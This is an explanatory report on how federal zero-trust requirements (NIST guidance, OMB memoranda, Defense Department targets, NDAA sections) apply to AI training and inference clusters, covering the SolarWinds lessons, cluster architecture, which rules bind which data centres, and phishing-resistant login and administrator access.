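# Zero-trust security requirements for federal data centres and their application to AI infrastructure

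## What zero trust means and what an AI data centre contains

Zero trust is a security model in which a computer system decides whether to grant each access request using evidence about the requester, and never on network location alone. Since 2021, US policy has required federal agencies to move to it. The model developed around office work, in which staff use laptops to open email, personnel records and web applications. The clusters of machines that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models work differently, and zero trust fits some parts of them well and others badly.

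### The perimeter and how it fails

Under the older model, an agency defended the edge of its internal network, placing firewalls at a few internet gateways to stop hostile traffic. Anyone who logged in from inside could then reach a broad collection of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard federal account of this model's weaknesses. It points out that a firewall at the edge does little against an attacker who is already inside, and cannot protect remote staff or cloud services outside the network. It also counts lateral movement, an intruder's passage from one internal system to the next, among the biggest challenges that federal agencies have faced.

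The SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in December 2020, showed the weakness on a large scale. Intruders had planted malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, and customers installed them as they would any other update. GovCIO Media's *What Government Can Learn About Supply Chain Security From SolarWinds Breach* quotes the security firm FireEye, which thought the campaign might have begun as early as spring 2020 and found that the intruders, once inside, had moved laterally and stolen data.

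SolarWinds sent the tainted software to an estimated 18,000 customers, according to *Cybersecurity* (2021), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The intruders could enter thousands of networks but broke into far fewer, choosing those with high intelligence value. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, a trade-press account of a later GAO report, says that SolarWinds estimated fewer than 100 customers were broken into and that a National Security Council official told GAO nine federal agencies were.

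Their methods after entry bear most directly on zero trust. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* describes investigations into the abuse of SAML tokens, the signed statements that an organisation's sign-on server issues to identify a user to other applications. Investigators found some of this abuse in places where they had found no affected copy of Orion. The National Security Agency told Krebs on Security (2020) that intruders who got in through SolarWinds might use such techniques to forge credentials and keep their access. Someone who can forge these tokens can sign in to applications without having to break into each one.

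The SolarWinds attack became a main argument for zero trust. Narrow rules on what the Orion server could reach would have hindered the intruders' spread, but a forged token would still pass a zero-trust check that examined only the token. The case supports checking several kinds of evidence at once, but it does not show that zero trust would have stopped the attack.

### Definition and tenets

The idea behind zero trust is older than the SolarWinds breach. Rose and colleagues trace it to a Defense Department strategy called "black core", which shifted protection from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised the case against relying on network location in 2004. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name.

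Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, one request at a time, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should grant the least privilege that the task needs, so that an account which has to read a file gets no right to alter or delete it. The working assumption is that an attacker is already present. An agency's own network therefore counts as no safer than public Wi-Fi. Their seven tenets, in plain words, are these:

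1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect, down to small devices that only send readings to a collector.
2. Every connection gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from a desk inside the agency must meet the same requirements as one from a hotel.
3. Access covers one resource for one session. Permission to open one database opens no other.
4. The rule that settles a request takes account of present conditions: who is asking, with what software and on what device. It may also take in the time of day and departures from usual behaviour.
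5. The agency monitors the condition of every machine that it owns or admits, and may refuse one that has known flaws or shows signs of tampering.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the agency repeats them as the session goes on.
7. The agency collects as much as it can about its machines, traffic and access requests, and uses the record to improve its rules.

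Rose and colleagues call these ideals and accept that an organisation may not fully achieve all of them. They expect most to combine zero trust with perimeter defences for an indefinite period. The tenets also allow flexibility that matters a good deal for AI clusters. Under tenet 3, trust may have been evaluated "sometime recently" and need not be evaluated immediately before each transaction. Tenet 6 calls for repeated checks at a rate that balances security against availability, usability and cost. The publication provides an explanation and a road map, but the deadlines came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in memorandum M-22-09, *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022).

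The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request, carries out the decision. NIST splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends out the resulting instructions, although some products combine the two.

The location of the enforcement point matters a great deal because it determines how large the trusted area is. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport checkpoint, beyond which passengers and crew mix in the boarding area and are all trusted equally. Zero trust tries to make that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the individual gate.

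### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a federal laboratory wants to read a stored model file. Under the perimeter model, being inside the building on an agency laptop, at her own desk, would have been most of what she needed to get access. Rose and colleagues describe the steps zero trust requires when an employee opens a personnel database, and the steps for a model file are nearly the same.

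A small program on her laptop, called the agent, intercepts her request to the storage system. A gateway directly in front of the storage accepts only connections that the policy decision point has approved. The agent and gateway together form the policy enforcement point. They communicate with the decision point over a control channel separate from the network that carries the laboratory's ordinary data.

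The decision point then draws on several sources. An identity system supplies her account, her role and the result of her multi-factor login, which might use a smart card and a PIN. A device inventory shows whether the agency manages this laptop, its operating system version and any missing patches. On some machines the hardware can sign part of that evidence, a practice called attestation. The people responsible for the file have set minimum conditions for opening it, which will be stricter for a trained model than for a staff calendar. Threat intelligence feeds may show that the laptop has contacted a suspect address.

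Access decisions can also take recent behaviour into account, if the agency can track it. In NIST's example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the system raises an alert when the count passes 100. An engineer who usually reads two model files a week and requests forty in one night would stand out in the same way. A decision point that evaluates each request on its own works faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the role of a stolen account. One that keeps a history catches more attackers, but it must store and update a record for every user and program.

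Agencies can check the evidence against a set of criteria, all of which the request must meet, or combine it into a weighted score and compare that with a threshold set for each resource. A score makes partial access possible, so the engineer might be allowed to read the file but not overwrite it.

If the answer is yes, the decision point issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway to open an encrypted connection from this laptop to this resource. The agency's policy may call for a fresh check after a set time, or when she asks for a different file, tries to change something or behaves oddly. The session closes when she finishes, its time runs out, she fails to re-authenticate or a security alert comes in. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, describes the same sequence, with continuous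 reassessment in real time.

### Where the trust goes

An organisation that adopts zero trust stops trusting the network and instead trusts a decision system and the evidence that feeds it. The popular slogan "never trust, always verify" is therefore misleading if taken literally. In the engineer's case, the gateway relied on the decision point, which in turn relied on the sign-on server, the device inventory and the rules that somebody had written for the file.

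Those components become targets. Rose and colleagues note that an administrator who can edit the rules can disrupt the whole organisation, by malice or by mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could admit devices that the rules would have kept out. If the decision point goes down, work stops, since no resource can connect to another without it. A thief can use the stored logs and rules to find which accounts are worth stealing. An attacker with valid credentials may still open whatever the account's owner could. Zero trust keeps the attacker from reaching other resources, and comparing the attacker's activity with the account's normal behaviour may expose the intrusion.

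NIST's remedies are to log and audit every change to the decision system's configuration, severely limit access to it, and run copies of it in several places. An agency still depends on the decision system, but that dependence is concentrated in a few machines, which the agency can watch more closely than a whole internal network.

### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large set of computers connected closely enough to work on a single problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft of non-binding NIST guidance, divides the cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. The division comes from *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which laid it out for supercomputers.

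*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes Isambard-AI, a national research machine in Bristol, England. The design has 5,448 accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI, and draws under 5 megawatts. US rules do not apply to it, but its builders worked from NIST's publications. Commercial AI data centres have since grown far larger, and Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that must scale to tens of thousands of accelerators.

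Researchers first connect to the cluster through a login node, an ordinary server where they prepare code and type commands. Isambard-AI's login nodes have no direct connection to the internet. One way to reach them is through a bastion, a stripped-down machine that only relays connections to them. Separate data transfer nodes bring in large datasets. Guo and colleagues observe that many centres avoid placing a conventional firewall in front of these nodes because it would slow the transfers.

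The management machines configure and monitor everything else, and only administrators may log in to them. They also run the job scheduler, usually a program called Slurm or, increasingly, Kubernetes. To run a program on the big machines, the researcher submits a job, which is the program together with a request for, say, 500 machines for two weeks. The scheduler starts the job when enough machines are free, whether or not she is present. Because the scheduler acts on behalf of users, it holds high privileges, which an attacker who captured it could acquire.

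Compute nodes run the data centre's workloads. Each contains ordinary processors and, in an AI cluster, several accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), with very fast memory in the same package. Special links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network such as InfiniBand joins the racks. The links and network form the compute fabric, over which accelerators exchange data. Much of the fabric's speed comes from remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Guo and colleagues warn that RDMA can bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and lose its protections. They add that, depending on the configuration, an intruder with full control of one compute node may have full control of all of them.

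AI data centres store data in parallel file systems and object storage. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers and can deliver terabytes per second to the compute nodes. Object storage is slower and cheaper, and holds raw text, images and video in quantities that reach exabytes (millions of terabytes). Together they hold the training data, the finished model weights (the numbers a model learns) and checkpoints, which are copies of a half-trained model saved during training. In most supercomputer file systems, the machine requesting a file also enforces the permissions on it. According to Guo and colleagues, a rogue machine that attached itself to the file system would have complete control of all its data.

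A cluster that serves users also needs an inference gateway, which supercomputers lack. The gateway receives requests from outside applications and routes each to a server that has the right model loaded. It can also limit how fast a user sends requests, filter sensitive content and log each request and response. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the gateway and the traffic in outside data expose the access zone of an AI data centre to greater risk than that of a supercomputer.

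### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and a large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of machines for weeks. In the most common arrangement, groups of accelerators each process their own share of the data in each small step and compute corrections to the weights. They then pool the corrections over the fabric, in an operation called all-reduce, and ordinarily wait for the pooling to finish before starting the next step. Traffic on the fabric comes in sharp bursts, and the slowest machine holds up the rest. Guo and Tomlinson write that at this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed node can halt a run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints from which the job can restart, and they must protect each one because it contains another copy of the weights.

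Inference is the use of a finished model. A request may last seconds, and many arrive at once from unrelated people and programs. The storage system handles many small reads, rather than the large reads typical of training. The model may also fetch documents from outside systems while answering. Users waiting for a reply notice delays that would go unnoticed in a three-week training job.

Training and inference both strain a model designed around office users and web applications. M-22-09 tells agencies to have users log in to applications rather than networks, and to start by encrypting DNS, which looks up internet addresses, and HTTP, which carries web pages. The exchange of corrections during training uses neither protocol. Once a run has started, machines make the requests, no person is present to re-authenticate, and RDMA bypasses the operating system, where access checks normally run.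 A delay too short for an office worker to notice would leave thousands of accelerators idle if it were repeated at every exchange, and a scheduled session expiry days into the run could stop it. Inference looks more like ordinary web traffic, but a gateway that forwards requests under its own identity removes the evidence of who made them, and an authorised user can do harm through the wording of a request that every access rule permits. Alam and colleagues write that supercomputer designers have typically met the demand for speed with a trusted domain for access and networking. This is the perimeter model on a smaller scale. Rose and colleagues similarly allow a single gateway at the border of an enclave for systems that cannot each have their own. The gateway may then be unable to protect each resource individually, and users may see resources that they have no right to open.

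## Which rules bind which data centres

NIST's advice allows a single gateway around a group of machines, but it does not release an agency from duties that Congress, the president or OMB has imposed. Those duties apply only to some data centres, and none of the binding rules on zero trust singles out AI clusters. Whether a rule applies usually depends on whose information a system holds and for whom it runs, much more than on the building or the chips inside it.

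### FISMA and the NIST controls

The other rules for civilian agencies depend on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information and the systems that process it, including systems a contractor operates on the agency's behalf. If a company runs a payroll server for an agency, the act covers that server but not the company's other business.

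FISMA leaves the detailed requirements to standards. The agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. It then selects safeguards from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls in areas such as account privileges, encryption, logging and physical entry. Most NIST publications are advisory, but FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, requires civilian agencies to use this catalogue. Before the system goes into service, a senior official signs an authorisation to operate and accepts the remaining risk.

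Several of the catalogue's controls, including least privilege, support zero trust. Others protect a network boundary, however, and an agency could satisfy much of the catalogue with well-maintained perimeter defences. The specific duty to adopt zero trust comes from presidential and OMB policy. FISMA requires agency heads to comply with OMB's security policies, which gives a memorandum such as M-22-09 its legal force.

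NIST can adapt the catalogue to a type of system by publishing an overlay, a ready-made selection of controls with notes on how to apply them. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for generative models, predictive models, AI agents and AI developers. Agencies do not have to follow an AI overlay unless they adopt it or a higher authority orders them to.

National security systems include those used for intelligence, for the command of military forces and for classified information. The zero-trust mandate applies to them through National Security Memorandum 8, a 2022 presidential directive, rather than through OMB's memoranda. The directive also applies the mandate to the other systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

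### Executive Order 14028 and M-22-09

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds intrusion came to light, and told agencies to plan for a zero-trust architecture. Executive orders bind the executive branch but not private companies, although agencies can pass requirements on to companies through contracts. The National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) still cites the order as the source of the federal mandate.

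M-22-09 turned the plans into a list of goals due by 30 September 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024. OMB wrote it for civilian agencies and took its definition of an agency from section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code. That definition covers cabinet departments and independent regulators but excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, some of which run supercomputers.

By the deadline, agency staff were to sign in through centrally managed accounts, with a second factor that a fake website cannot capture. Agencies were to have a full inventory of their devices, encrypt their DNS and HTTP traffic, treat every application as if it were connected to the internet, and begin to label sensitive documents automatically. OMB calls the strategy a starting point, not a comprehensive guide to mature zero trust, so an agency could meet every dated goal and still be far from mature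 zero trust.

In the memorandum, OMB requires agencies to encrypt and authenticate all traffic, including internal traffic, "as soon as practicable". This requirement covers more of an AI cluster than the dated goals do, because it applies to the internal traffic on the compute fabric. However, OMB set no date for that traffic, so an agency that finds encryption impracticable at the fabric's speed could argue for waiting.

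Agencies' duties under M-22-09 did not end when its deadline passed, and it is fair to treat the memorandum as current policy. In January 2026 OMB cancelled two memoranda on software suppliers, M-22-18 and M-23-16, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). It has also replaced the logging memorandum on which M-22-09 relied, as FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* reports. Neither change cancelled M-22-09. In November 2026 a CISA official was still judging agencies' progress under it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). In the same week, GAO published an audit that tested 22 civilian agencies against selected OMB and NIST guidance and found that 17 fell short.

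### CISA's maturity model

OMB took the headings for its goals from CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model*, which agencies use to describe their progress towards zero trust. The model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three further areas apply to all five pillars: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance.

The second version of the model, from 2023, defines four stages for each pillar. At the traditional stage, staff configure access by hand and the rules rarely change. At the initial stage, an agency has begun to automate some access decisions and link a few security tools. At the advanced stage, most controls run automatically and combine evidence from several pillars, so a fault on a laptop can affect what its owner may open. At the optimal stage, the system grants each permission only when a task needs it and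 adjusts its rules as conditions change.

In the network pillar, a traditional network has a few large zones behind a firewall. At the optimal stage, an agency uses microsegmentation, with small zones around individual applications and a rule for each permitted connection. An agency can be at different stages in different pillars, and an AI cluster probably will be. Its login nodes might have advanced identity checks while its compute nodes share a single traditional network.

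CISA's zero-trust maturity model is guidance that does not require agencies to reach any stage by a set date, and the goals in M-22-09 do not all correspond to the same stage. But FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* explains that OMB does expect agencies to document the zero-trust maturity of their high-value assets and high-impact systems. It also reports that the Department of Health and Human Services tracks its component agencies with CISA's model instead of a central plan. A cluster that trains AI models on sensitive federal data could well be a high-value asset, in which case the agency would have to document the cluster's maturity but would not have to reach a particular stage.

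### What M-25-03 required

M-25-03, the federal policy written specifically for data centres, does not mention zero trust. OMB issued it on 14 January 2025 as *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (2025). Congress had passed that act in December 2023 as part of the annual defence law. The act replaced an expired programme for closing and consolidating data centres, and directed OMB to set requirements for security, resilience and availability.

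M-25-03 applied to the large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. It defined a data centre as a permanent or semi-permanent structure, or a dedicated space within one, that operated persistently in a fixed place. The facility had to house computing equipment, which could include "high-performance computing devices", and host information or systems that other systems, or users on other devices, could reach. A room holding only network switches, power equipment or print servers did not count. An AI cluster meets every part of the definition, and OMB expected agencies' growing use of AI to raise demand for such machines.

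OMB classed the sites it covered as agency-operated or contractor-operated. A site was agency-operated if the agency owned, operated or maintained it directly, or leased it. It was contractor-operated if a contractor owned, operated or maintained it on the agency's behalf, which could include co-location, where an agency rents space in a commercial building alongside other tenants. The definitions can overlap, because a data centre that the government owns and a company runs fits the wording of both.

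By default, M-25-03 excluded a private data centre if its only connection with an agency was a commercial cloud service sold to many kinds of customer. OMB reasoned that an agency often cannot apply its own rules to such a site. The site was covered only if the agency decided that it counted as contractor-operated and that applying the requirements was practicable. This exclusion would not apply to a facility built for one agency, since it does not serve a wide variety of customers.

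Agencies had until 14 January 2026 to bring their own sites into compliance. For contractor-operated sites, the deadline was that date or the contract's first renewal, extension or replacement, whichever was later, and agencies had to comply only "to the greatest extent practicable". The requirements would never have fallen due for a hosting contract that first came up for renewal in June 2027, because M-25-03 expired on 30 September 2026.

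Most of the requirements concerned management and uptime. Agencies had to put decisions about buying and running data centres under their chief information officer, work out how much downtime each hosted system could tolerate, and reduce the risks of exceeding it. New sites needed automated monitoring and an assessment by specialists in energy efficiency. An existing site counted as new if an agency substantially upgraded it, and upgrades to power, cooling, networking and computing equipment could qualify. Installing a large group of accelerators at an existing site could therefore have triggered the stricter requirements for new sites.

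M-25-03 added little on information security. OMB wrote that effective implementation of FISMA, with the appropriate NIST controls, should guide agencies, and that systems a contractor uses to manage a site should follow the agency's risk policy. The memorandum does not use the term "zero trust" or cite M-22-09. It was firmer on physical protection, where agencies had to follow the process of the Interagency Security Committee, which sets standards for federal buildings.

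The federal Chief Information Officers Council's page *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* confirms that the statute's provisions and memorandum M-25-03 ended on 30 September 2026. M-25-03 therefore no longer requires the central role of the chief information officer, the energy assessments or the availability procedure. Its expiry removed no zero-trust duty, because the memorandum contained none. FISMA still governs the data centres' systems, M-22-09 still applies to the civilian ones, and the physical-security process is based on a separate executive order.

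### FedRAMP and purchases of cloud services

Agencies that buy commercial cloud services rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs and Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A provider documents its controls against a baseline drawn from SP 800-53, and an assessor tests them. Agencies can reuse the results, but each must still authorise its own use of the service.

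A FedRAMP authorisation covers a defined set of services and systems, not everything the provider owns, and it does not certify that the provider has a zero-trust architecture. M-22-09 still governs the agency's use of those services. For example, when an agency encrypts stored data in a commercial cloud, OMB requires it to use key-management tools that reliably record decryption attempts even if an intruder has taken over the application.

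According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a GSA contract clause in effect since 19 October 2026 covers the agency's purchases of language-model systems that receive or produce government data. The seller must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle the data, and may be responsible even if another company controls the model. The clause exempts commercial products in which the language model is incidental. Because it binds through the contract, it does not apply to a developer that sells no such system to the government, directly or through others.

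### The Defense Department's target level

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, follows its own strategy, published in October 2022, which has seven pillars. Five roughly match CISA's: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, and network and environment. The other two are automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. CISA applies both across its five pillars instead of treating them as separate ones.

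The strategy divides its pillars into 45 capabilities, and those into 152 activities, the individual pieces of work. Ninety-one activities make up the target level, which an article on the site of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) describes as the minimum needed to protect the department's data and systems. The other 61 belong to the advanced level, which officials expected to require of only some systems, perhaps including national security systems. In June 2026, however, MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* reported a timetable under which every component and supporting contractor would reach the target level by the end of fiscal 2027, on 30 September 2027, and the advanced level by fiscal 2032.

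Some of the target activities in NSA's primer apply directly to a machine hall. They include dividing data centres into large zones and then smaller ones, protecting data in transit, issuing certificates to devices and other non-human requesters, and authorising access to software-controlled computing resources. None of them mentions accelerators or RDMA, but a defence AI cluster still falls within the programme, so its operators have to work out how each activity applies to it.

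NSA's guidelines of January 2026 sort the 91 target activities into a discovery phase (14 activities), phase one (36) and phase two (41). In the discovery phase, an organisation identifies its users, data and machines. It builds a secure foundation in phase one and starts to integrate its separate tools in phase two. NSA says that the phases are not doctrinal and that organisations can adapt them to their own environment. The guidelines are one way to meet the deadline, which the department set.

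A newer strategy may change the details. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reported that the department expected to release version 2.0 around March 2026 and to extend it to weapons, industrial equipment and critical infrastructure. The department does not appear to have released it publicly. In late November, Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, still gave the end of fiscal 2027 as the date for the target level and called the deadline self-imposed. The date comes from the department's own strategy, so the department could move it without an act of Congress.

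### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress has addressed the security of defence AI more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections bear on the systems inside AI data centres, but neither mentions zero trust.

Section 1512 concerns the defence department's own practice. It gave the secretary of defence 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, according to an unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover testing, monitoring, staff training and threats particular to AI, such as tampering with a model, extracting it through repeated queries, or planting instructions in the text it reads. The secretary also had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on current practice, its gaps, and commercial tools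 that could control access to AI systems or protect them while they run.

Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the department acquires, followed by a change to the defence purchasing rules, or similar action, to make contractors follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines a covered company as one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department, which can include data centre operators. The protected material includes source code, training data and model weights.

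Section 1513 applies the strictest requirements to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers would most want. These requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's task and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. The framework must draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible. That series includes the zero-trust publication by Rose and colleagues, so the department could add zero trust to the framework, but the statute does not require it to.

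The framework has no due date. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the department owed Congress only a status update by 16 June 2026, and that its existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors took years to finalise after Congress first provided for it. Contractors should not assume that section 1513 already gives them a list of technical duties.

No public copy of the section 1512 report, the June policy or the status update appears to exist. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published three weeks before the August deadline, described the report as still owed. Departments do not always publish what they send to committees, so the lack of public copies does not prove that the dates passed without action.

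Further requirements may follow. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that section 1533 of the same act calls for a framework for assessing AI models, with security requirements, by June 2027. If enacted, a Senate bill, S. 5601, would make the largest defence AI suppliers report how they control access to models and prevent the theft of weights. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that two senators introduced it on 29 September 2026.

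### Recent presidential orders

The executive orders on AI infrastructure have focused on getting data centres built. Executive Order 14318, of July 2025, speeds up permits for large projects and directs the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make land available. It revoked an earlier order, 14141, which had also opened federal sites to AI developers. The July order sets no zero-trust standard for tenants on federal land.

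Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, concerns AI and cyber defence. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) describes a clearinghouse through which companies may, but need not, have the Defense Department scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release.

Three days later the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which applies to the military and the intelligence agencies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that agencies must use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they rely on. They must also test these systems for security. The contract terms could affect how a supplier administers a model after delivery, because they must prevent the supplier from materially changing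 it remotely.

### An Energy Department supercomputer

UT-Battelle, a contractor, operates Frontier, a government supercomputer for open science at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. FISMA applies because the company runs the machine on the Energy Department's behalf. M-22-09 binds the department, but the laboratory falls outside the statutory definition of an agency. The department therefore has to write the memorandum's requirements into its contract with UT-Battelle and its own directives, and how fully they apply to Frontier depends on the wording of those documents.

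Where OMB's zero-trust rules apply to Frontier, staff and contractors need phishing-resistant logins, and access decisions must take into account at least one fact about the user's device as well as the user's identity. OMB extends the login rule to outside "partners", but each agency decides whether that group includes university users, of whom Frontier has many. The requirement to encrypt internal traffic, which has no deadline, covers the compute fabric in principle. The Defense Department's target level does not apply to Frontier, and M-25-03, which clearly covered it, has expired.

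El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work on nuclear weapons. For that work it counts as a national security system, so its zero-trust mandate comes through National Security Memorandum 8 instead of M-22-09. Two Energy Department supercomputers of similar design can therefore fall under different rules because of the information they process.

### An agency's racks in a shared commercial building

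When a civilian agency installs its own servers and accelerators in a locked cage it rents in a commercial data centre, FISMA, the SP 800-53 controls and M-22-09 apply as they would in a federal building, because the machines belong to the agency. The agency may not treat a request as safe just because it comes from the building's network or from its own cage.

M-22-09 places no duty on the landlord, and the neighbouring tenants' machines are outside the federal rules unless they too process government information. Equipment that the landlord shares among tenants, such as door locks, cooling controls and power management, is the difficult case. M-25-03 advised that a contractor's systems for managing the site should follow the agency's risk policy, but that provision has lapsed. FISMA may still apply if the contractor runs a system on the agency's behalf. Otherwise the agency has to write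 its terms into the lease. If the tenant were a defence agency, the target level would replace M-22-09 for the racks.

### A commercial cloud that serves a model to an agency

When an agency uses a provider's AI model service, both have duties. The agency must meet M-22-09's requirements for how its staff sign in, the devices they use and the keys that protect its stored data. The provider needs a FedRAMP authorisation that covers the model service, not just another of its products, such as storage. If the agency bought the service through GSA after the new clause took effect, the contract may add duties on government data and subcontractors.

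None of this obliges the provider to apply zero trust throughout its business. Federal requirements may not apply at all to the cluster on which it trained the model, if that cluster is separate from the authorised service. M-25-03 presumptively excluded such commercial sites even before it expired. Section 1513 could eventually close part of this gap, since it covers the weights and training data of systems that the Defense Department acquires, but the contractor rules have to exist first. The agency cannot transfer its responsibility under FISMA to the provider. In a 2026 report on cloud contractors, GAO calls working with providers on these controls a vital part of reducing the risk to agency systems.

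### A private laboratory's training cluster on leased federal land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory, for private AI data centres. If an AI company leases land at one of them, builds a cluster with its own money and trains a model for commercial sale, federal ownership of the land does not make its computers federal information systems. The company is not working on the agency's behalf, so FISMA and M-22-09 do not apply to the cluster, and M-25-03 did not apply either. FedRAMP does not apply until the company offers a cloud service to an agency.

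The lease can change this, because the government may require particular access controls as a condition of using the land, and the company would then be contractually bound to implement them. A defence contract could also bring part of the cluster under section 1513, but that section covers only technology that the department acquires, so it would not cover a model still in training for other customers.

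A private company's AI training cluster may hold model weights that a foreign intelligence service would value far more than the contents of an ordinary agency server room, yet no general federal rule requires the company to adopt zero trust there. If the same company sells an agency a much smaller model through an authorised cloud service, that smaller system is subject to more federal security requirements than the training cluster.

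## Identifying administrators, researchers and running jobs

A zero-trust system must identify who or what is making each request. On an AI cluster, the requester may be a researcher at a login node or an administrator who controls thousands of machines, but most often it is an unattended job. The identity goals in M-22-09 deal almost entirely with people. For running jobs, agencies have NIST guidance and open-source tools but must do much of the engineering themselves.

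### What OMB requires at login

OMB requires each agency to run a central identity system that its applications can use, and tells agencies to consolidate their separate login systems as far as is practical. An employee then has one account, which the agency can disable promptly when she leaves. The system should also support people who log in through scripts and command-line tools, as most researchers on a cluster do.

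Agencies must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of evidence of a user's identity. The check must take place at the application, not just at the entrance to a private network. On a cluster, the applications include the login nodes, the administrators' consoles and any web page for submitting jobs. A centre does not meet this requirement if it checks the second factor only at its bastion and then lets users move freely among the machines behind it.

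The third requirement is that agencies consider at least one fact about the user's device in each access decision. OMB lists this as a required action but, in its explanation, says only that agencies' systems "should work to incorporate" such information. An agency can easily meet the requirement for its own laptops, but it will know much less about a visiting university researcher's computer.

### Why a hardware credential defeats a fake login page

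An attacker can build a copy of a laboratory's login page and persuade a researcher to open it. She types her password and then the six-digit code she receives by text message. The fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, and the attacker is logged in. The code shows that she received the message but not where she typed it. Codes from a phone app have the same weakness. With push notifications, she approves a login that the attacker started.

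OMB notes that attackers can automate phishing cheaply and at scale. It therefore tells agencies to require phishing-resistant authentication from staff, contractors and partners for routine access, and to stop accepting texted codes, voice calls, one-time codes and push notifications. The two methods it names are the government's Personal Identity Verification (PIV) smart card and Web Authentication, an open standard that works with security keys and most consumer devices.

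With Web Authentication, the researcher's security key creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the laboratory's site when she enrols, and the private key stays in the hardware. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, her browser adds the address of the open page, and the security key signs both. On the fake page the address is wrong, so the browser finds no matching credential, and the real site would reject a signature made for another address. This protects her even if she notices nothing suspicious. A PIV card can achieve the same result by signing data from the encrypted connection her computer is setting up, because that signature is not valid for the attacker's separate connection to the real site.

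Most researchers reach a login node through SSH, an encrypted command-line connection, rather than a browser. An SSH key signs data specific to one connection, so a fake server cannot reuse the signature. But an ordinary SSH key is a file that an intruder on the researcher's laptop can copy. Storing the key on a smart card or hardware security key that never releases it prevents this.

The hardware protects only the login. Malware on the researcher's laptop can use a session she has already opened, and someone who forges sign-on tokens, as the SolarWinds intruders could, does not need her card. An attacker may also claim to have lost the card and ask for a new one. OMB advises agencies to make account recovery slow and difficult to abuse, for example by checking the person's identity face to face or over live video.

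### Administrators and two-person approval

Administrators can do far more damage than researchers, so centres commonly give each administrator an ordinary account for email and a separate one for managing the cluster. If an administrator opens a malicious email attachment, it runs without administrative powers.

The second account does not need to be powerful all the time either. Under just-in-time access, an administrator who has to replace a failed storage server requests rights over that server, gives a reason and receives them for, say, two hours, after which the system withdraws them. A thief who steals her credentials the next day can do little with the account until somebody grants it new rights. NSA's list of target activities for the Defense Department's programme includes two on moving privileged users into a managed system and one on periodic authentication.

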